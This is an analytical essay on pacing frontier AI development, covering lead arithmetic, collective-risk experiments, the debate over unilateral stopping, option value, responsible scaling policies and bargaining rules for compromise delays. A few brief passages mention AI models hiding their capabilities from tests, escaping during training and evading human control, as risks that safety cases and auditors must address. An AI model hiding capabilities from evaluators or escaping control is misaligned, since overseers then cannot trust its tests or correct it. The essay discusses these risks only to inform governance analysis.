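Whether a company or country can accept such delays depends on which rival it has in mind. If CA23 is right, the 14-day wait, which brings a delay of roughly a month, could use up Anthropic's whole lead over its American competitors. A good reason to put the wait into law is that none of these companies would lose ground to the others if all of them had to wait. Häggström objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that rivals will do the same, arguing that somebody on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it.

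A law would still leave China as a rival that does not slow down. Anthropic has suggested that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12–24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and from distilling American models (training its own models on their outputs). A 60–90 day wait would fit comfortably within such a lead, while a 15% cap would use up half or all of it. But Anthropic only hopes for this lead, and it says Chinese developers have so far trailed closely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise says China uses smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.

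Copying changes the arithmetic, however. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If each month of American delay holds China up by half a month, a six-month lead lasts through a 12-month delay:

longest affordable delay = lead ÷ (1 − share of the delay passed on to the rival)

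This is in tension with Anthropic's plan to stop the copying. If China could no longer copy, American delays would no longer slow it, and each month of delay would shorten the US lead by a month. Stopping the copying would still be worthwhile if it lengthened the lead enough. An 18-month lead with no copying allows 18 months of delay, compared with 12 in the example above.

Parrack (2026) thinks a lead in months is the wrong thing to measure in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and computing power substitutes for researchers and other workers as AI takes over more work. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies can't. If China has one unit of computing power and four American companies share nine units equally, each company has 2.25. If each company could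 use only 15% of its computing power for capabilities research, it would have 0.34 units for that research, while a pooled Chinese project that used 64% of its chips for research would have 0.64.

American companies could answer a Chinese surge by moving chips back from customers to research. A cap therefore leaves them a reserve of chips, which a ban on building data centres would not. This reserve makes the cap strategically safer, but it is also an overhang that makes a sudden jump in AI capabilities possible.

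Leicht's main argument against a pause is that development would resume from a worse position. He sees today's position as lucky, because several private companies lead the field and democracies control most of the supply chain. If only the United States paused, he expects chips, money and talent to move to places where American voters have no say. He also thinks Congress would be likely to pass a US-only pause, since a moratorium at home is much quicker to arrange than a treaty.

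The best reply to Leicht is that if democracies control the supply chain, as he assumes, a country that refuses to pause can't quickly become a new centre of AI development. Leicht answers that supply chains migrate over time, which is a stronger objection to a ten-year pause than to a one-year one. His argument is also weaker against a research pause that lets companies keep selling AI, because investors would have less reason to leave. A related fear is that people might never restart AI development once they had stopped it. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers this unlikely, because people won't forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

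### When an agreement needs nearly everyone

Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one company stops, the total falls to 34%, and if four stop, it falls to 10%, so every company that joins an agreement to stop reduces the risk. But if the catastrophe comes from whichever company first reaches some level of capability, and all five are close to it, a partial agreement is another half measure that falls short of a threshold. Four companies could stop and barely reduce the risk, and their engineers and customers might even move to the fifth.

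Economists have studied such situations in the laboratory, mostly with climate change in mind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, with no refunds. If the group's payments reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, everyone faced a 90%, 50% or 10% risk of losing all of it, depending on the group.

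A fair share was €20 each. The middle columns below show what a student could expect to take home if everyone in the group behaved alike:

| Risk if the group falls short | All pay €20 | All pay €10 | All pay nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €3 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €15 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €27 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At the two higher risks, paying half is the worst of the three options, because the group pays and gets no protection. Yet even at a 90% risk, when reaching the target was clearly in everyone's interest, half the groups failed.

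Those students knew exactly how much they needed to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know. Each member of a group of ten had 20 chips. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Members could propose a target and pledge an amount before they decided how much to contribute.

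Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and the loss became almost certain. People still proposed ambitious targets but then contributed much less.

The incentives explain why. With a known threshold of 150, if the other nine members have contributed 135 chips, the tenth can reach the threshold for €6 and avoid losing €15. With a threshold somewhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the contributor, who also gets the 5-cent payment, but the chip may cost €1. The ten members together gain €2 from it. The group would do best to contribute all 200 chips, which guarantees safety, but each member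 does better by holding back the expensive ones.

If the range were only 145 to 155, each chip in it would lower the risk by ten percentage points and be worth €1.55 to its contributor, so even an expensive chip would be worth contributing. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line, with groups often avoiding the disaster when the uncertainty was small and almost never when it was large.

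For AI, this suggests that research into where the danger begins could improve each government's own policy and also make cooperation worthwhile for governments that would otherwise leave it to others. The result also counts against relying on a complete stop just because it would surely be enough, since the students failed to cooperate even though they too had an option that was sure to be enough.

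We can't infer from these games how likely an AI treaty is. The players were students who all believed the experimenters about the danger, whereas AI developers disagree about whether there is one. A student who held back money kept only a few euros, but a country that refuses to slow down might hope to dominate the others. On the other hand, only a few companies and countries are at the frontier of AI, and they have months to negotiate and could punish cheats and check on one another. Larsen and Dean propose that independent auditors verify how each company uses its computing power. In a supplement on robust auditing, they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to deceive the auditors.

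### The dispute over stopping alone

In November 2026, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone argued about what a company should do if its rivals won't stop. Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* had criticized a position he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under this position, companies that take the danger seriously should stop even if their rivals don't, their employees should resign, and countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

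Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes Alexander's essay before disputing it. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He supports working for it but expects it to fail, and he thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on the fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, careful companies stay ahead of careless rivals, pause together at the critical point, and work on safety until the rivals have almost caught up. No one can carry out this plan if the careful companies have already stopped.

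Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may fail and that the world should prepare for this. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that a few more resignations would hurt this fallback plan. People who leave and explain why can alert the public and politicians, which may help under either plan, while those who stay and advance capabilities use up time. He adds that extreme versions of unilateral stopping could do harm, and that the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to.

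Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Plan C fails this test because any company or country can decide that it is the good one and must therefore get there first. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and cruder calls for American dominance.

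Alexander replied that he had always put bargaining first, with a pause among the most careful companies as his second choice. He rejects surrender once bargaining has failed. He thinks war is evil, for instance, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, answers with other comparisons. If drug cartels were arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a militia planned to overthrow it first and restore democracy later, the government should arrest both. The comparisons differ in how dangerous the better side is. A Ukrainian victory doesn't threaten to destroy Ukraine, but an AI built by a careful company might still kill everyone.

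The earlier example can put a number on this. A careless rival again brings a 50% chance of catastrophe, and suppose that if everyone stops, the chance is 2%. If the careful company stops alone, it may or may not persuade the rival to follow. Stopping lowers the risk if the chance of persuading the rival is above

(rival's risk − careful company's risk) ÷ (rival's risk − risk if everyone stops)

| Risk if the careful company carries on | Chance of persuading the rival that would justify stopping |
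|---|---|
| 8% | Above 88% |
| 20% | Above 63% |
| 35% | Above 31% |
| 45% | Above 10% |

Two people can agree on how likely the careful company is to persuade its rivals by stopping, and still disagree about whether it should stop. Someone who thinks the company is far safer than its rivals should side with Alexander unless stopping is very likely to persuade them, while someone who thinks it is only slightly safer should want it to stop even if the chance of persuading them is small.

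Buterin's objection applies to the left-hand column. If five companies each believe they are by far the safest, at least four are wrong, so a company should distrust its own estimate of how much safer it is. Alexander's best reply is that some companies are more careful than others, and that an outsider can judge this without relying on the companies' own claims.

In the table's example, the moderate policy of a six-month delay that fits within the company's lead lowers the risk from 20% to 8%, which makes stopping alone much harder to justify. If the lead is under a month, as CA23 expects, the delay achieves little and the case for stopping is almost as strong as it would be without it. Either way, a company can pause and then resume if nobody else pauses, as Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*.

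## Compare the midpoint with a policy that can change course

A company that pauses, but resumes if no other company pauses, has a conditional policy, which sets in advance what evidence will make it stricter or looser. Someone torn between racing and stopping can often do better with a conditional policy than with the midpoint, which commits them to an amount of restraint that will probably be wrong. A conditional policy may let them race or stop, depending on which turns out to be right.

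### What it is worth to wait

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out an early version in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves a wild valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it can't get the valley back once it has built the dam. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra benefit that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is true even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

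Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their simplest example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with even odds, and stay there. In today's money, at an interest rate of 10%:

Build now: −1,600 + 2,200 = $600

Wait a year, then build only if the price rises: 0.5 × (−1,455 + 3,000) ≈ $773

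Building now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth more because the company then never builds a factory that loses money. The company could also build a half-size factory now and decide about the other half next year. That is worth about $686, the average of building now and waiting, so building half now gives up half the benefit of waiting.

In the earlier example, suppose that pausing for a year would give researchers time to run a test that shows whether alignment is easy or hard. If it is easy, racing after the pause is worth 95 instead of 100, because the benefits arrive a year later.

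| Policy | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Half measure | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Stopping | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Pause for the test, then race or stop | 95 | 60 | 77.5 |

The half measure here is the favourable one, which provides most of the safety of a full stop for half the sacrifice. Even with all of that safety, it would be worth only 70.

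### What can go wrong with waiting

The conditional policy wins so easily because the example assumes a perfect test, a pause that people can lift and a government that acts on bad news. Each assumption can fail. Taking them one at a time, the half measure catches up when the failure is this likely:

| What could go wrong | Chance at which the half measure is as good |
|---|---|
| The test gives the wrong answer | 26% |
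| The test shows that alignment is easy, but nobody lifts the pause | 71% |
| The test shows that alignment is hard, but companies race anyway | 42% |

Matthew Barnett raised the problem in the second row during a 2023 debate on pausing AI, which the Astral Codex Ten essay *Pause For Thought* summarizes. He pointed to supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. With these figures, that worry would have to be very strong to justify a half measure.

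The last row gives a better argument for the middle. A half measure already in force provides its safety now, while a conditional policy relies on people to keep a promise later, when they may have strong reasons to break it. Someone who thinks governments and companies would probably ignore a bad result should prefer the half measure, at least if it does provide partial safety.

The evidence also has to arrive in time. Companies that keep racing while researchers run the test lose nothing if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, the catastrophe may come before the result. In the example, racing during the test is better than pausing only if the chance of the catastrophe coming first is below one in 12.

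### Responsible scaling policies

The best-known conditional policies in AI are responsible scaling policies, also called if-then commitments. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, which sorted models into safety levels and set required safeguards for each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the key provision, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

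In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) explained why he supported such policies although he would have preferred something stricter. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company.) If everyone had shared his views, the world would have paused at once, advanced a little further only when it was clear how to do so with negligible risk, and paused again before the next dangerous step. He thought that pausing, or alternating between pauses and small advances, might plausibly go on for decades.

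He doubted that campaigning for a pause would produce that one. It might instead produce a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their chips and algorithms, followed by very fast progress when the ban ended. A promise to pause under certain conditions could also appeal to people who thought the danger was remote, since they wouldn't expect the conditions to arise.

Both of Karnofsky's policies are conditional, but they have opposite defaults. Under his ideal pause, companies stop until there is evidence that the next step is safe. Under a responsible scaling policy, they continue until tests reveal a danger that their safeguards can't handle.

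Readers of Karnofsky's post argued about whether Anthropic's conditions were clear. One critic complained that the policy left open when the company would pause, for how long and what would allow it to resume. A defender replied by quoting the tests and safeguards for the next safety level. Another reader agreed that the trigger was clearer than the critic had suggested, but thought that most of the quoted passages left the decision to experts and that none covered the length of a pause. The safeguards can still determine when a pause ends, because the company may resume once they are in place, but this doesn't help much if nobody knows how to build them.

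### How the promises have fared

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections of its third safety level because it couldn't rule out that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, though it hadn't established that it could. In this case, the policy worked much as its supporters had hoped. However, about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A month before that, OpenAI had revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

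A much larger change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out what safeguards would keep risk acceptable at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. The new version dropped that commitment. According to the news site Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

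People then disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an admission that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was the company's fault. A participant replied that employees had described the policy in exactly those terms more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

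A company is right to change a conditional policy if researchers discover that one of its thresholds measures the wrong thing. But Anthropic's stated reasons for changing its policy concerned rivals and regulators, not evidence that its models were less dangerous than it had thought. It could reasonably argue that pausing alone would only let a less careful company get ahead. In that case it should have stated the exception in 2023, when it already had rivals, so that nobody would rely on a promise it might drop because of competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does have an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

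The next test came in November, when Anthropic reported on its threshold for the use of AI in AI research, which it would meet if AI's help doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through the company's filings for its sale of shares. In one amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next, on November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. But in a document dated the day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about a single model.

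One strength of this policy is that the company acts on what it expects, because a company that waits until it has observed a dangerous speed-up may have little time left to respond. It is harder to tell what the company did differently because of the policy. Twenty days later, Amodei announced the 14-day wait for new models and the delay to the next one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. Amodei adds that no incident prompted the delay, and he doesn't mention the threshold in that passage.

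One commenter wondered whether the delay was genuine, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, and planned to spend those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were deceiving people about something so public, someone inside the company would blow the whistle.

Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to want the development its threshold warns about. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. He also thought the company intended to do little on its own to pace development beyond letting in outside evaluators. The steps it took in November went further, so he may have been too pessimistic, but any company in this position will be tempted to read unclear evidence as permission to continue.

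### When the evidence is unclear

A policy of carrying on until a test shows danger can become racing by default, without anyone breaking a promise, if the results stay inconclusive. Suppose, in the test example, that racing is perfectly safe while the test is running and that companies continue what they were doing if the result is unclear.

| Chance that the result is unclear | Race until the test shows danger | Pause until the test shows safety |
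|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 77.5 |
| 20% | 74 | 74 |
| 50% | 65 | 69 |
| 100% | 50 | 60 |

If the test will give a clear result, racing while waiting for it is slightly better than pausing because it avoids the delay. Pausing is better once the chance of an unclear result rises above 20%, so anyone writing a conditional policy should think hard about what will happen if the evidence never settles the question. Tests of AI can also mislead, for instance if a model hides what it can do, and they come too late if the model escapes during training.

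A company may also struggle to act on a clear result. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that angry researchers could break a pause from inside, or leave and speed up a competitor, which gives companies a strong incentive never to start one. It recommends warning researchers early and giving them other projects, or even several years of paid time off.

Placing the burden of proof on the company seems to solve the problem of unclear evidence. It would have to present a safety case, an argument that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and halt development if outside auditors were not convinced. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives the AI Futures Project's reasons for expecting this to fail:

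- Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let companies continue, so a safety case could become a stamp of approval for dangerous work.
- A model can do harm even if its maker never uses it, because someone might steal it or the recipe for making it.
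- If a company promises to stop later, others have little reason to believe it, while stopping now at some cost proves that it is serious. A late stop might also leave too little time for an international agreement.
- A company that might have to halt after a bad result has a reason not to run the riskier tests, such as those for hacking.

Westover also worries that safety cases could hold up development for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and might let an adversary get ahead. He would rather restrict AI research now, while scientists learn how to assess the risks and governments try to negotiate an international ban. For example, companies might have to use models at least six months old for that research.

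Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes the strongest case for demanding proof in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that if a private company's work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone, its safety case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power and commercial flight. He also argues that the law should forbid the company to proceed until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear standards. Engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how AI does, so AI companies might be unable to meet such a standard, and by Carlsmith's reasoning they would then have to wait. Westover expects that auditors would approve them, so the two disagree mainly about whether auditors would dare to refuse.

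Westover's colleague Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable for now, but he still wants the government to be able to block models because he thinks that is better than trusting the companies. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. A fixed limit on AI research also requires judgement, since somebody has to choose the limit and decide when to lift it. Its advantage is that it takes effect before the disagreement about risk is settled.

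### Saving the pause for the right moment

*Pause For Thought* describes a conditional policy called a surgical pause. The leading companies would continue development until just before somebody could build dangerous AI, then stop for almost the full length of their lead. If China were two years behind, they would stop for just under two years. They would wait until then to stop because researchers learn most from the most capable models, which is much the same reason Bostrom gives. A leading company could do this alone, but it would gain more time if others joined.

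Its supporters admit that they might not recognize the moment or know how long the lead is. They suggest being very conservative about both, which means pausing earlier and for less time than would be ideal.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Davidson guesses that an international pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI is capable enough to help solve the problems it causes, so he would rather have one in two years than now. If the world will only manage one pause, his figure implies that waiting is better as long as the later pause is more than a tenth as likely to happen as a pause now. This ignores the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime. He also concedes that quibbling over the exact date might do damage if it made getting any pause less likely.

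The problem with a surgical pause is that its supporters can always say "not yet." When AI doubles the pace of its own improvement, as Anthropic now expects, the right moment to pause may well be close. Anyone who supports such a pause but thinks November 2026 was too early should be able to say what they are still waiting for.

### Building the brakes first

Nobody can carry out a conditional policy without some means of stopping. Carlsmith calls creating those means "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is strong even for people who don't want to stop today. He argues that opponents of restraint must either deny that continued AI development could realistically leave humanity dead or disempowered, or accept that their plan for scenarios in which only significant restraint would save humanity amounts to letting everyone die.

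The example with the test shows how much the ability to restrain AI could be worth. A country that can't restrain AI can only race, which is worth 50. If it can restrain AI but has no test, it can choose the half measure, worth 65. With both, it can pause for the result and then race or stop, worth 77.5. A test alone adds nothing, because the country races whatever the result. These values support the request for tools to restrain AI in the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One signer wrote that people should build them "before we need them".

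The ability to slow or stop AI development also carries risks, however. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power and centralize control of AI development, and that it could unwisely cede power to authoritarian states. An agency able to halt every large training run would also have enormous influence over who may build AI. He concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to stop, but that the available ways of using it could do more harm than good, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

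### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The conditional policies so far depend on evidence about AI, which is difficult to interpret. Irving proposes a pause that depends mainly on how rivals respond. A frontier company would announce that it had stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too. It would move the researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them. If others didn't follow its example, it would resume training. Irving wants the company to define the pause to suit its own teams, because that is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. The company would then adapt the definition as others joined.

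Whether rivals would follow depends on their incentives. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each hunter wants to join the hunt only if the others do. He imagines two countries:

| Who rushes to build superintelligence | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
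| We build it first | 50% |
| The rival builds it first | 60% |
| Neither side rushes | 10% |

If the rival is rushing, we have reason to rush too, because we would be slightly safer and would prefer a world that we led. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that added risk. It can therefore be stable for both sides to rush or for both to hold back, and a side that assumes the other will rush may cause it to do so. A country whose leaders don't believe in the danger could rush even if its rival holds back.

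Irving's pause would help show which situation the companies are in. The careful company in the earlier example, which has a six-month lead, could pause for three months and watch its careless rival. If the rival also stopped, the risk of catastrophe would be 2%. If not, the company could spend its other three months on safety too and finish just ahead, with a risk of 8%. The pause would have lost it nothing, since 8% was the best it could do alone. But the promise to resume protects a company only if its pause is shorter than its lead. With a one-month lead, a three-month pause would let the rival win, and the risk would be 50%.

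Because the leading American companies are so close together, a trial would have to be short, perhaps too short for rivals to respond. A rival that wanted to win could also wait for it to end. But a rival that feared AI, and feared losing more, would have a reason to respond before the offer expired.

Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to accept the simpler-looking alternative, a promise to pause if others pause first. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies' intentions, which companies don't usually do. His own version has a similar problem at the end of the pause. If a rival delayed one model and continued everything else, the company would have to decide whether that counted as following.

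### What would change the policy, by how much, and who decides

Supporters of a middle policy often call it flexible, but a policy doesn't become conditional just because someone could change it later. To tell the difference, ask what observation would change it, by how much, and who decides:

| Policy | What would change it | By how much | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy of 2023 | Capabilities outrun the required safeguards | Training pauses | Anthropic |
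| Irving's pause | Rivals don't follow | Training resumes | The company that paused |
| Amodei's waiting period, as a law | An agency's judgement | The wait of 60–90 days becomes "substantially" longer | The agency |
| A five-year pause, because one side wants ten years and the other none | Nothing | Not at all | Nobody |

The answers can reveal a weakness even in a conditional policy. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. Keeping that promise would change the company's course completely, but it depends on what the company believes, and no particular observation would oblige the company to change its mind. The dial that Leicht describes is meant to be conditional, but somebody would still have to choose what to measure and set the speed.

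The question of who decides includes who may change the conditions. Anthropic gave reasonable answers to the other two questions in its original policy, but it could remove its promise to pause, and did so before ever having to keep it. A law or a contract with an outside body would have made the promise harder to remove.

A fixed rule can often become a conditional one with a few more sentences. For example, a law might require a company to wait 60 days before using a new model for capabilities research. It could add that the wait starts again if licensed testers find a serious fault in the last 20 days, and falls to 30 days for the next model if they find none in three models in a row. It could also require the testers to find faults that others had secretly planted, so that a careless search would never lead to a shorter wait. If the testers couldn't reach a conclusion, the wait would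 continue.

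## Judge a compromise made to win agreement

A law with a 60-day wait and rules for changing it still needs the votes of people who disagree about AI. They may settle on a wait that none of them thinks is best, as the two villages settled on a four-metre wall. That can be sensible for all of them, because rejecting a compromise often leads to no agreement rather than to the policy they wanted. To judge a compromise, we need to know what would happen without it and whether another deal would have given both sides more.

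### What happens if talks fail

Suppose AI companies want to delay superintelligence by two years and campaigners want to delay it by ten. Each side loses one point for every year the actual delay is shorter or longer than it wants. If talks fail, the companies race and there is no delay, so the companies lose 2 points and the campaigners lose 10.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed that two sides should choose the settlement that maximizes

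one side's gain over no agreement × the other side's gain over no agreement

| Delay | Companies' gain | Campaigners' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 years | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 years | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 years | −2 | 6 | None, because the companies refuse |

The Nash solution is two years, which is what the companies wanted. The six-year midpoint isn't possible, because the companies would prefer no agreement to it.

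Now suppose that failed talks might instead lead to a public backlash and a 12-year ban, which would cost the companies 10 points and the campaigners 2. The solution then depends on how likely the ban is:

| Chance of a ban if talks fail | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 years |
| 25% | 4 years |
| 50% | 6 years |
| 100% | 10 years |

The midpoint is the solution only when failure to agree would hurt both sides equally. Opening demands don't affect the solution. An accident that turned the public against AI would change it by making a ban more likely. This is one way to understand Leicht's advice to techno-optimists, who may prefer accepting some pacing now to risking a crackdown later.

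Nash derived his rule from four conditions: no other settlement is better for both sides, two sides in identical positions get the same, the units in which each side measures its gains don't matter, and removing options that neither side chose doesn't change the settlement. People choosing cameras violate a condition much like the last one. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced that last condition with one that leads to a different rule, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. With no chance of a ban, their rule gives a delay of two years and eight months, which is still far from the midpoint.

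Neither rule shows that a settlement is good policy. If superintelligence is safe only after a six-year delay, a two-year deal is too short. Bargaining also favours the side that has less to fear from failure. Suppose again that the chance of a ban is 50%, but the campaigners come to believe that racing without any agreement would be 20 points worse for them than they had thought. The Nash solution falls from six years to two, because they now believe they have more to lose without a deal. If the companies instead come to believe this about themselves, it rises to ten. Campaigners therefore gain much more by convincing the companies of the danger than by raising their own demands.

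### Meeting halfway rewards exaggeration

Negotiators often split the difference. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can settle on an obvious point because each expects the other to expect it. Halfway is usually the most obvious point, and settling there saves time.

The trouble starts when people know in advance that they will meet halfway. If the companies ask for two years and the campaigners for ten, the midpoint is six. If the campaigners say 20 instead, it becomes 11, which is longer than even they want. Their best answer is 18, which gives exactly ten. To get back to two years, the companies would have to ask for a delay of minus 14 years, perhaps in the form of subsidies to speed AI up. If nobody can ask for less than zero or more than 20, the companies end up saying zero and the campaigners 20, and the delay is ten years. The outcome then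 depends on how outrageous a demand each side can make, and a legislator who listens to them learns nothing about what either side believes. (An outrageous demand can also make a smaller one look moderate, even if nobody averages the two.)

When many people vote on a number, taking the median avoids this because nobody gains by lying about the number they want. The median is the middle answer once the answers are in order. Suppose five legislators want delays of 0, 2, 3, 10 and 12 years. The median is 3 and the mean is 5.4. If the last legislator says 50 instead of 12, the mean jumps to 13 but the median stays at 3. That legislator can change the median only by naming a figure below 3, which would shorten the delay. The legislator who wants two years can likewise only raise the median, moving it further from two.

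In *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980), Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules have this property. He considered rules that treat voters equally and never choose a figure that everyone would want to change in the same direction. Those that never reward a false answer are all medians, but some count fixed votes that nobody casts alongside the real ones. With five legislators there are four fixed votes. If two are for no delay and two for a very long one, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If one is for no delay and three are for a very long one, the median of all nine votes is ten years. Any two of the five legislators can then lengthen the delay, so a parliament could use this rule to lean towards caution without encouraging anyone to exaggerate.

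The same method works for two sides. A neutral expert writes down a figure before hearing either side's demand, and the delay is the median of the three numbers. If the expert writes 7 years and the sides want 2 and 10, the delay is 7 years. It is still 7 if the campaigners ask for 20 instead of 10.

The median takes no account of how much people care. Two legislators who think their children's lives are at stake count for no more than two who are mildly irritated by regulation. Moulin's result also assumes that each voter has one favourite figure and likes other figures less the further they are from it. Somebody who thinks that only a ten-year delay would work may prefer no delay to a useless one of five years. Here are three legislators, one of whom thinks like this:

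| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No delay | Five years | Ten years |
| B | Five years | Ten years | No delay |
| C | Ten years | No delay | Five years |

Legislators A and C prefer no delay to a five-year delay, A and B prefer five years to ten, and B and C prefer ten years to none. Whichever option wins, two of the three legislators would prefer one of the others, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. So if a half measure might be worthless, there may be no compromise that would survive a majority vote against each alternative.

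### Do arbitrators split the difference?

Labour disputes provide evidence about meeting halfway. Many American states forbid police officers and firefighters to strike, and some of these states send pay disputes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. Carl Stevens warned in *Is Compulsory Arbitration Compatible with Bargaining?* (1966) that if arbitrators split the difference, each side would make extreme demands and neither would make concessions before the hearing. He proposed requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's final offer instead of a compromise.

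Awards tend to lie between the two offers, sometimes near the middle. But as Henry Farber pointed out in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration* (1981), this would also happen if arbitrators ignored the offers. If both sides expect an arbitrator to award a raise of about 5%, the union will ask for a bit more and the employer will offer a bit less. The award will then be near the middle because the sides placed their offers around the award they expected.

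To separate the two explanations, Farber and Max Bazerman gave practising arbitrators 25 invented pay disputes in which the facts and the offers varied independently. *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (1986) reports that the arbitrators formed their own view of a fair award from facts such as what similar workers earned. When they could choose any figure, they also gave the offers some weight, but less when the offers were far apart. When they had to choose one offer, they tended to choose the one closer to the award they thought fair. So arbitrators split the difference to some extent, but an extreme demand mostly leads them to rely less on the offers.

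Stevens's proposal punishes exaggeration more directly. Suppose an arbitrator thinks five years is the right delay. If the companies offer two and the campaigners ask for ten, the companies win because two is closer to five. The campaigners would have won if they had asked for seven. Several states adopted final-offer arbitration for public employees, and Major League Baseball has used it for players' salaries since 1974.

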